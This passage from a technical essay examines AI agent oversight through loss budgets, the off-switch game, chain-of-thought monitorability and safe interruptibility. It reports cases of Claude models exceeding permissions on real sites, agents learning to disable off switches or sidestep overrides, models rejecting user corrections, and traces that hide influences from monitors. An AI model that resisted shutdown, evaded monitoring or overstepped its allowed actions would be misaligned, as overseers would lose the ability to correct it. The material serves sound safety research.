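Σ (μ<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>t</sub>) ≤ B

The agent also has a maximum number of trials, since otherwise it could keep sampling a good option forever.

Suppose the company's present method succeeds with 60 per cent of orders. A failed trial uses 0.6 of the budget and a success restores 0.4. Each of the nine methods that work half the time therefore uses 0.1 per trial on average, and the best method restores 0.1. Trying all ten in turn uses an average of 0.08 per trial. As Sequential Halving removes poor methods, the average trial uses less of the budget.

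SHPRR therefore gives the early rounds a larger share of the budget. A round that starts with *n* options gets a share proportional to *n*<sup>α</sup>, where the designer picks α between 0 and 1. The table shows how SHPRR divides a budget of 40, assuming the best method survives every round.

| Round | Options left | Average loss per trial | Budget, α = 0 | Budget, α = 0.5 | Budget, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
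| 1 | 10 | 0.08 | 10 | 14.8 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.06 | 10 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.03 | 10 | 8.1 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 6.6 | 4 |

Any budget left over from one round carries over to the next. In one synthetic test, SHPRR with α = 0.9 found the best option in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for an existing method that divides the budget equally. When one option was far better than the rest, another algorithm did better, with 99.8 per cent compared with about 90 for SHPRR. Nouli and colleagues also used ratings from the New Yorker's caption contest, where the options are several thousand captions. In two of the three contests, SHPRR with α = 0.5 found the funniest caption in 53 and 72 per cent of runs. They recommend α = 0.5 when little is known about the options.

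The cap applies to the agent's actual total loss, which is stricter than capping its average or expected loss. Results lie between 0 and 1, so no trial can lose more than 1, and SHPRR enforces the cap by ending a round when less than 1 remains in that round's budget. This scale works better for failed orders than for disasters. If the agent erases a customer's records and the program logs this as an ordinary failure, it takes 0.6 from the budget, and two successful orders more than make up for it.

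The designer could instead score an erasure as 0 and squeeze all ordinary results into a narrow range near 1. An erasure would then use up almost 1 unit of the budget. But a round can begin only if at least 1 unit remains, so any budget that allows experiments would also allow an erasure. A cap on total loss cannot permit ordinary failures while ruling out a single catastrophe, so the designer has to exclude the dangerous option separately.

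A loss budget also misses harms that the reward does not record, such as a breach of privacy, and harms that appear after the experiment ends. An average-loss budget also lets many small gains offset one severe loss. Both kinds of budget let the company's gains offset losses to a customer, who may not have agreed to the experiment.

### When trial actions reach real sites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described several cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

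According to Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form asking for information about an unsolved homicide, and the model submitted an invented sighting. The police treated the message as spam and did not pass it on to investigators.

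Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open accounts, log in, give personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. WebOperator's rule would probably have flagged the submit button, but it would only have postponed the click. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts the intended delivery of content to outsiders in its highest class, even if someone can delete the message later.

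The cases Anthropic categorized show that an exercise meant to produce examples can affect people outside it. They are not evidence that minimizing simple regret causes such behavior, because the categories describe what the models did without tracing it to a search objective.

An agent may also be wrong about whether its actions are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

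In a true simulation, treating each attempted break-in as a harmless trial would have been correct. But an agent could allow for the chance that the system was real. If it put that chance at 1 per cent, and a real break-in would do a thousand times more harm than the trial was worth, it should not make the attempt. This works only if the agent's estimate of that chance is sensible. Cutting off the agent's network access works whatever the agent believes. After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

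## Will an agent that puts a price on thinking still accept oversight?

Cutting off an agent's network access also prevents much of the work that people want agents to do. A milder safeguard is for a person to approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it. An agent that calculates the value of computation (VOC) would treat asking for approval as one more computation.

### What a supervisor's answer is worth

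*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version of this choice. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or announce its plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off.

A person who always chooses well stops the action exactly when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without the person, the robot would take the better of acting and switching itself off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Deferring to the person therefore adds

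E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the parallel with a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

Suppose an agent writes a script to clean up a company's database. It believes the script is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, because the script might delete records the company needs. Running the script at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If the agent defers to a reliable supervisor, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, which averages 9. Deferring therefore adds 2, the chance of the bad case times the loss the supervisor prevents. In the original game, waiting doesn't reduce the payoff. If waiting reduces it by 3, perhaps because the database is offline in the meantime,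 the agent runs the script without asking.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If this one is wrong about 10 per cent of good scripts and 10 per cent of bad ones, the average falls to 8.1 − 0.2 = 7.9 and deferring is worth only 0.9. With an error rate of *e*, deferring is worth 2 − 11*e*, which reaches zero when *e* is about 18 per cent. Most of that decline comes from the supervisor blocking good scripts. Deferring is worth nothing if the supervisor approves everything and −7 if the supervisor blocks everything.

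The agent's own estimate of the danger matters just as much:

| Agent's probability of the bad case | Value of a reliable supervisor | Value of one who errs 10 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| 1% | 0.2 | −0.81 |

The negative values are more worrying than the small positive ones. An agent that puts a small positive value on oversight may skip the question to save time, but it has no reason to interfere with a supervisor who is watching anyway. An agent that puts a negative value on oversight expects to do better if nobody can intervene, even when asking takes no time. The agent would sometimes be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

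### When the agent's beliefs or goals are wrong

Suppose the script has a 10 per cent chance of deleting needed records, but the agent estimates 1 per cent. If the penalty for asking a question is 0.5, the agent calculates a benefit of only 0.2 and doesn't ask. The real benefit is 2, so it loses 1.5 on average each time it doesn't ask. Redoing the calculation won't reveal the mistake, because the same wrong probability makes the script look safe and asking look pointless. The more the agent underestimates the danger, the less likely it is to ask, even though a supervisor would then help more.

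Making the agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies would strengthen its incentive to defer but also make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from strengthening its incentive to defer grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot wants whatever is good for the person. An agent that instead earned reward for every script it ran would have no reason to ask the person first, because it would learn nothing about that reward from a refusal and would only be stopped from earning it.

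Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit: in their game, the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself whether to act. An agent that weighs computations usually does have other sources. If a trial run on a copy of the database would catch the same mistakes as the supervisor with less effort, the agent would choose the trial run. That is sensible for mistakes the trial can reveal, but less so if the script works perfectly and the company doesn't want those records deleted.

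Later papers relaxed the assumption that people are rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is only boundedly rational, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about the person's preferences. But uncertainty alone is not enough. In the table above, an agent that gives the bad case a 5 per cent probability is uncertain and still prefers to do without the fallible supervisor.

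### A purchase or a requirement?

In 2017 Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, showed that if people sometimes give orders against their own interests, a robot that infers what they want can serve them better than one that always obeys. But the robot does worse if it has the wrong idea of what people care about, and they suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

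Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that programming errors in the robot's reward function can remove its incentive to accept shutdown. Carey argued for considering systems that would still obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified part worked correctly, whereas the game's result requires the robot's beliefs and goals to be right in general.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an AI system's deference to a doctor's deference to a patient. A doctor may be confident that a patient should take an anaesthetic to help with sleep, and still let the patient decide. On this view, the patient's refusal is binding whether or not it gives the doctor new information. The paper also warns against too much deference. People could die if an AI system running a city's electrical grid shut it down because one person said so.

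These arguments support always requiring approval for some actions, whatever the agent thinks the answer is worth. In the database example, with a reliable supervisor and questions that cost 3 each, this rule loses 1 per script if the true chance of disaster is 10 per cent and gains 3 if it is 30 per cent. If those are the only two possibilities, a designer should impose the rule when there is more than a one in four chance that the agent has underestimated the danger.

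Requiring approval has weaknesses too. The system has to recognise which actions need approval, and it may do so only roughly, as WebOperator's rule for flagging risky clicks did. A supervisor who has to answer hundreds of questions a day may also become careless. It therefore makes sense to require approval for a short list of severe actions and let the agent decide whether its other questions are worth asking. The grid example mainly concerns who should have the authority to answer, and a designer could address that by requiring two people to agree to a shutdown.

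### Do language models ask when it pays?

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven open-weight models could either answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert of stated accuracy. A correct answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert, but consulting incurred a fee and a penalty for waiting. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with a score of −0.5 or lower, while a wrong answer of its own scored zero. The models still consulted the expert on 21 to 94 per cent of trials, depending on the model.

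The seven models also responded weakly to the expert's accuracy. When consulting carried no penalty, raising that accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent should have raised the rate of consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual change was between −4 and +6. A small penalty of 0.1 points made four of the models consult more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points. All seven consulted more when they were less confident, so their choices were not random, but they did not respond sensibly to the penalty for asking or the benefit they could expect from it.

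The models choose badly partly because they have trouble combining the numbers. Given only the accuracies and costs, they picked the better action 59 to 69 per cent of the time. When they were given the expected score for each action, that rose to between 83 and almost 100 per cent. But adding a table of these scores to real questions made three models' own answers less accurate, in one setting by 6 to 36 points. Fine-tuning reduced the loss from bad choices by 59 to 87 per cent on new questions with familiar costs, but it also made the models less consistent across situations in which consulting was worth the same.

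You et al. held fixed the answers that eight models and an expert model had given to 2,000 trivia questions, and had a simple program outside the models choose between them by expected score. The program earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. It did about as well using each model's average accuracy as using the model's confidence on each question.

The typical error in these tests was to ask too often. A habit of asking that ignores benefits and drawbacks gives no assurance that the agent will ask when a great deal is at stake, though it may look reassuring.

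Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, studied a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 including the eventual fix, and a question to a person costs 3. The person answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, unhelpfully 15 per cent and wrongly 5 per cent. A robot whose own diagnosis is right 40 per cent of the time should expect a cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80 per cent the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even accuracy depends on the price of a question:

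| Cost of a question | The robot should ask if its accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

The six open vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not follow this rule. How often they asked did not depend on the price, even when it changed fourfold. Their stated confidence was unrelated to whether their diagnoses from camera images were correct. In a related test without the option of asking, some models seemed cautious because they usually answered that the cause could not be determined. In three of the six cases examined, moving that answer from the end of the list of options to the beginning reduced its use from 78–100 per cent to 0–6 per cent.

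When the models did ask, one answer raised their accuracy to between 70 and 81 per cent, roughly the reliability of the person answering. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on the model's measured accuracy and the stated costs, not on its confidence. This solves part of the overconfidence problem, because the accuracy figure comes from outside the agent, but it works less well for a new kind of failure, on which nobody has measured the agent's accuracy.

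Results are better when a program does the weighing explicitly. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent compare the expected benefit of a question with the burden on the user before asking it. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test, Ask2Decide, in which some facts are known only to a person. A solver calculates how much worse the agent's plan could be without each fact. Control cases include facts that would leave the plan unchanged, so an agent that asks about everything wastes questions.

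According to OpenAI's own description, its GPT-6 Astra model asks for input when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, it continues on sensible assumptions, except on consequential decisions, where it waits. This combines a judgement of value with something like a requirement, but the model still has to judge which decisions are consequential.

In the experiments by You and colleagues and by Pathak and Krishna, the other party supplies an answer, and nobody forbids the model to do something it was about to do. These experiments are evidence about when models look for information, but only indirect evidence about whether a model would accept a refusal.

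### What a price per token removes from the trace

An overseer can also learn what an agent is planning by reading its reasoning trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains why this often works. Today's language models can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in succession without writing anything down, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because models learn from human writing. Models also often reason in writing on easier tasks, where they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues warn that both the need and the tendency to reason in writing are fragile, and that a penalty on length might lead a model to skip important steps.

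The theory suggests why. Under a reward that penalizes longer reasoning, like De Sabbata and colleagues', a sentence can raise the reward only if it makes the correct answer more likely. Suppose a model has followed a hint from the user and could admit this in 20 tokens. Adding the admission to a chain of 100 tokens would lower the reward by about 0.018 without improving accuracy, and the reward doesn't include the benefit to the overseer.

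OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour from the model's trace. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI describes the decrease as substantial in the model card and reports it across most output lengths. Shorter traces alone are therefore unlikely to explain it.

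Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested the effect of length directly. They trained three small reasoning models with a hard limit on length, a target length stated in the prompt, or a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. They then introduced an outside influence, such as a sentence in a medical question saying that most colleagues favour a wrong answer. A second model, the monitor, read only the trace and judged whether the influence had changed the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the monitor catches real influences without raising false alarms.

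The trained models mostly stayed monitorable. When the influence was the user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original, although some traces were 70 per cent shorter. On the medical questions, most models lost 0.1 or less. The exception was the shortest target, 512 tokens, which lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

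The heavily shortened traces hid the influence in two ways. When Qwen3-8B followed the planted sentence, the monitor judged that the trace had ignored it in 40 per cent of answers, against 6 per cent before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the colleagues' view but presented it as confirming a medical argument. A trace's length relative to the model's usual length predicted the damage better than its absolute length did, so an operator can't set one safe minimum for every model.

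Lewis-Lim and colleagues also checked whether a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases, which they use as a measure of faithfulness. After training, traces helped significantly less in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method, mainly because the models had become less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for hardly anyone else. After training with a target length, it also predicted diabetes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose, though its traces still named glucose as the main factor. In a study by He and colleagues, a different kind of training made the length of reasoning more regular, but that helps an overseer little if the answers become erratic.

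Some shortening did no harm. The hard limit cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 42 per cent without lowering faithfulness, and rewarding it for relative brevity cut them by 65 per cent and slightly raised faithfulness. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that allowing longer answers in training reduced monitorability. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 0.36 on a similar score with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, although it solved slightly more problems with the higher limit. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the extra room encourages diffuse, redundant reasoning. They tested one small model trained on mathematics, but their results and those of Lewis-Lim and colleagues together suggest that pressure to be brief mostly removes padding until it becomes heavy enough to start removing the reasons.

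Length is only one of the training pressures on reasoning traces. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that traces become less informative when the reward is wrong. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the traces of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still tries to avoid such grading because it expects that enough pressure would eventually reduce monitorability.

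### Adding legibility to the price

If the VOC leaves out the overseer, a designer could add what is missing:

net value of further reasoning = expected improvement in the decision − price of the tokens + value to the overseer of what the tokens reveal

In principle, the last term is another value of information. Suppose an overseer who sees only the database script catches half of the bad scripts, and one who can also read a clear trace catches 80 per cent. If 10 per cent of scripts are bad and each would lose 20, the clear trace is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.6 per script. The model should write it if the extra tokens cost less than that. An agent that believed only 1 per cent of its scripts were bad would value the trace at 0.06. The designer should therefore set this term, for the same reason the designer should decide which actions need approval.

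The nearest thing to such a term in practice comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They reward a trace for carrying information about the output that follows it. For each prompt the model writes several traces, each with an output. The program then calculates

log p(output | prompt, its own trace) − log [average of p(output | prompt, trace) over all the traces]

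and divides the result by the length of the output. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, and the difference is log(0.8/0.35) = 0.83. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the difference would be zero, because reading the trace would tell an overseer nothing about what the model was going to do. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that increasing this quantity generally improves monitorability.

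Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, then applied their reward in a separate stage. Another model rated the traces from 0 to 4.

| Test | Rating before shortening | Rating after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
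| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

So a model can regain some legibility by using a modest number of extra tokens. However, the ratings had not fallen far, and it is hard to say how many more bad plans an overseer would catch at a rating of 3.65 than at 3.48. Without that figure, a designer can't convert legibility into the same units as tokens and correct answers.

The ratings use two scores proposed in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Legibility measures whether a person can follow the text, and coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. On difficult problems, five leading models of the time scored between 95 and almost 100 per cent on both. Emmons and colleagues included only problems that the models had solved, to avoid confusing unclear reasoning with lack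 of ability. They also say that the scores do not show whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning. The medical traces that cited colleagues as mere confirmation could score well on both and still mislead an overseer about why the model chose its answer.

Anwar and colleagues' reward measures how much information the trace gives about the output, so a trace that simply stated the output in advance would score well without giving any reasons. Monitoring can also fail when the model needs its trace to reach the answer, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) demonstrate on hard prediction tasks in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

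*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and proposes a separate indicator for each. A single legibility term would have to combine them, so a model could offset failing one condition by doing well on another, even though failing any one is enough to defeat the monitor.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers measure monitorability during training and possibly return to an earlier version of the model if the score declines. This avoids having to set a penalty for lost legibility. As with required approval, the model can't trade legibility for shorter answers. Developers still have to decide how low a score is too low, and Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear what level is enough for safety in a given use.

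## Can such an agent be interrupted safely?

An overseer who reads a bad plan in a trace has to be able to stop the agent. But the agent may have no usable result at that moment, so stopping it can lose hours of work, or it may have learned to keep people from stopping it. Researchers use the word "interruptible" for agents that avoid either problem, but the problems are largely separate. An agent that always has a good answer ready may still have learned to disable its off switch.

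### An answer at any moment

Interrupting an agent need not waste the work it has done if it uses an anytime algorithm, which always has an answer ready and improves it with time. Dean and Boddy also wanted a computer to be able to suspend such an algorithm and resume it with negligible overhead.

Many other algorithms need to know their deadline when they start. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) introduced these as contract algorithms. A contract algorithm gives a proper answer if it runs for the time set at the start, but may return nonsense if stopped earlier. Sequential Halving is an example, because it needs a fixed number of samples. This was a serious drawback in *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to find the best program for each of many games. Games vary so much in length that nobody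 could say in advance how many could be played in the available time. The paper describes a variant that repeats the shortest possible full run and pools the results of all runs so far.

A more general remedy works for any contract algorithm. The computer runs it for 1 unit of time, then starts again with 2 units, then 4, 8 and so on, and always keeps the answer from the last finished run. The runs up to length 2<sup>k</sup> take 2<sup>k+1</sup> − 1 units altogether. The worst moment for a stop is just before the next run finishes, because the computer has spent the time but doesn't have the answer yet. By then nearly 2<sup>k+2</sup> − 1 units have passed, and the best finished answer comes from the run of length 2<sup>k</sup>. The ratio of the two is

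(2<sup>k+2</sup> − 1) / 2<sup>k</sup> = 4 − 1/2<sup>k</sup>

So if the agent is stopped at any time after the first run, it has an answer from a run at least a quarter as long as the time elapsed. If the units are seconds, the 64-second run finishes at 127 seconds. An agent stopped just before then loses almost all of that run and has only the answer from the 32-second run.

Doubling is the best growth rate. If each run is *b* times as long as the one before, the same reasoning gives a worst ratio of *b*<sup>2</sup>/(*b* − 1) in the long run. This is 4 for *b* = 2, and 4.5 for *b* = 3 or *b* = 1.5. Zilberstein et al. showed in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no sequence of runs on a single processor can have a worst ratio below 4. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve this ratio,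 under very mild assumptions.

More processors help, because their runs can finish at staggered times. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) proved that the best possible factor for *m* processors is (*m* + 1)<sup>(m+1)/m</sup>/*m*, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

A forecast of when the stop will come is of limited help. The computer can shift its doubling schedule so that a run ends at the forecast time. The finished run is then half as long as the time elapsed if the forecast is right, and still at least a quarter as long if it is wrong. But *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that an arbitrarily small error can undo the whole gain, because the run is still unfinished if the stop comes a moment early. A forecast that gives a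 probability for each stopping time is less fragile. The expected time elapsed is then at most about 2.77 times the expected length of the finished run, and in the hardest case the advantage shrinks gradually as the forecast gets worse.

All these factors apply to running time, and the loss in quality may be larger or smaller. In Horvitz and Breese's example, the value of a result after *t* seconds was 1 − e<sup>−0.1t</sup>. A contract algorithm with that profile gives an answer worth 0.98 if its time limit is set in advance to 40 seconds. Under the doubling schedule, a stop at 40 seconds could leave only the answer from a ten-second run, worth 0.63. At 200 seconds, the difference would be less than 0.01.

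### Stopping a language model mid-thought

A reasoning model that is still writing its trace has not committed to an answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can give a good answer on demand. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, and repeated the tests on larger and smaller models. The tasks were 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the MATH-500 set, the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They let a model finish each problem, then cut its trace at points between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through, inserted an interruption and let the model continue.

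Wu and colleagues imposed a hard stop by closing the reasoning section of the output, which forced the model to answer. The models then behaved roughly like anytime algorithms, with later stops giving higher accuracy. Hard stops reduced accuracy most on AIME problems of intermediate difficulty. They made almost no difference on the easiest problems and little on the hardest, which the models often got wrong anyway.

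But closing the reasoning section early on a hard problem sometimes led the model to keep reasoning inside its answer, making some answers up to ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. They also tried inserting the opening of the final answer, such as the start of a block of code. On mathematics problems, this usually made the answers shorter but less accurate. On programming problems, it had little effect because the models kept reasoning in code comments. The small Qwen3-1.7B sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. On one problem about ages, it answered 12, then worked through the steps and arrived at the correct answer, 24. An operator who measures only the length of the trace would miss this computation. An operator who needs the model to stop at once has to end the program that runs it.

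A request to hurry leaves the model free to decide how much more to think. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally shortened their output in response, while Magistral's hardly changed. Accuracy held up on the easier problems. But it fell by up to 30 per cent on the AIME and LiveCodeBench problems, where some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic, and count a case whenever the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1 per cent of the space it has left. Panic accounted for most of the lost accuracy. The table shows how often it happened with GPT-OSS-20B.

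| Share of the trace written before the request | Panic on AIME (per cent) | Panic on LiveCodeBench (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 30.5 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| 70% | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 4.9 |

In one case, the model had to find the probability that a lottery player wins the grand prize, given that she wins some prize. It had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and one of those wins the grand prize, so the answer was 1/115. When told to hurry, it set up the right division but wrote 1/105 and stopped. A few more tokens would probably have caught the error. An agent that weighed the value of thinking would respond to greater time pressure by dropping the least useful steps first, and a quick check of the last line would be among the last steps it dropped.

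The larger GPT-OSS model panicked more often than the smaller one, with the 120B model panicking in 53 per cent of cases and the 20B model in 31 per cent. A method that makes models reason in terse notes also raised Qwen3-8B's panic rate, from 3.8 to 13.1 per cent on AIME problems interrupted at 30 per cent.

Wu and colleagues also changed the task midway. They altered each problem, for example by giving a triangle two sides of 10 units instead of 8, and inserted a correction while the model was working. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the correction came late. Although the instructions had told the models to expect updates, the models often treated the correction as doubtful and went on solving the old problem. GPT-OSS did this far less than the others. At the 30 per cent mark, this behaviour accounted for roughly four in five of the errors.

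For a supervisor, this may be the most worrying of the three results, because a correction is useless if the agent reasons its way to rejecting it. Wu and colleagues partly fixed this by adding a few sentences in the model's own voice saying that it had verified the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the AIME and programming problems. But the model had not verified anything, so the same sentences might also make it accept a false correction from someone else who could write into its trace.

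These experiments cover single interruptions of models that were working on a self-contained problem without tools. Providers of closed models generally don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning, so Wu and colleagues could only imitate the set-up with GPT-5.4-Mini by having it write its reasoning as ordinary text. All three problems appeared, but the researchers caution that this does not test the model's native reasoning. The results also aren't evidence that models try to avoid being stopped, because a model that keeps reasoning in its code comments may just be doing what its training rewarded.

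### How an agent can learn to avoid the off switch

An agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions even if no one intends it to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the owner wanted it to go out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) puts a similar agent in a small grid with a button that disables the interruption. If shutdown gives a return of zero, the agent gains by preventing it when it expects positive rewards and by seeking it when it expects negative ones.

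Orseau and Armstrong propose preventing interruptions from affecting what the agent learns about its task. When the operator presses the button, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, such as standing still, as though it had chosen those actions itself. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually makes the choices that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

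Some agents fail this test. In another of their examples, an agent can stay in a safe spot and earn 0.9 per step, or move on and earn 1 per step. Each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier, so moving on is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. But after moving on, the agent reaches a place where an operator can force it to take an action that earns nothing. If this happens at least half the time, moving on is worth at most 1.75, which is less than staying, so an agent that accounts for the interruptions never goes where anyone can interrupt it.

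Whether a learning agent falls into this trap depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After the agent earns reward *r* and reaches situation *s*′, both methods move the estimate towards a target, in which γ sets how much later rewards count:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(*s*′, *a*′)
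- Sarsa: *r* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent will take the best action next, even if the operator has just forced it to take another. In the example, its estimate for moving on therefore stays at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa averages the forced actions into its estimate, which is then no more than 1.75, and the agent learns to stay in the safe spot.

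Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a simple modification. They also show that even an ideal agent too powerful for any computer to run can be safely interruptible, at least in worlds without randomness. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the harder case of several agents learning together, where interruptions can change the joint policy they learn.

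The proof for Q-learning rests on strong assumptions:

- There are finitely many situations, and the agent can get from any one to any other. This excludes permanent changes, such as erasing a database that has no backup.
- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and the guarantee holds only in the limit. An agent that is still learning may behave differently.
- The reward function is correct, so that interruptions are the only thing that could lead the agent astray.
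- The button sometimes fails. If it always worked, the agent might never explore the situations in which people interrupt it. The chance that it works has to approach 1 over time. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the chance of failure after *t* steps is *c*′/log *t*. With *c*′ = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. A smaller *c*′ makes the button more reliable, but the agent then explores less.

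Even when safe interruptibility works, the agent learns nothing from being stopped. The warehouse robot would keep walking out into the rain, and the operator would have to fetch it every time.

### Which kinds of training create the incentive

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that Sarsa also ignores interruptions if its update uses the action the agent would have chosen itself, instead of the one the operator forced on it. This version of Sarsa still learns about its own policy. Their result rules out the common explanation that Q-learning differs from Sarsa in its response to interruptions because it is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about the best behaviour while following some other behaviour.

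An agent can get around a supervisor who overrides its actions in two ways. The first is to steer towards situations with less supervision, for instance by hiding or disabling the off switch. The second is to change its immediate behaviour to avoid setting off the override, or to change its internal structure so that an overseer who inspects it sees nothing wrong.

| What the training optimises | Incentive to seek less supervision | Incentive to deceive or sidestep the override |
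|---|---|---|
| Value assuming the best next action (Q-learning) | No | No |
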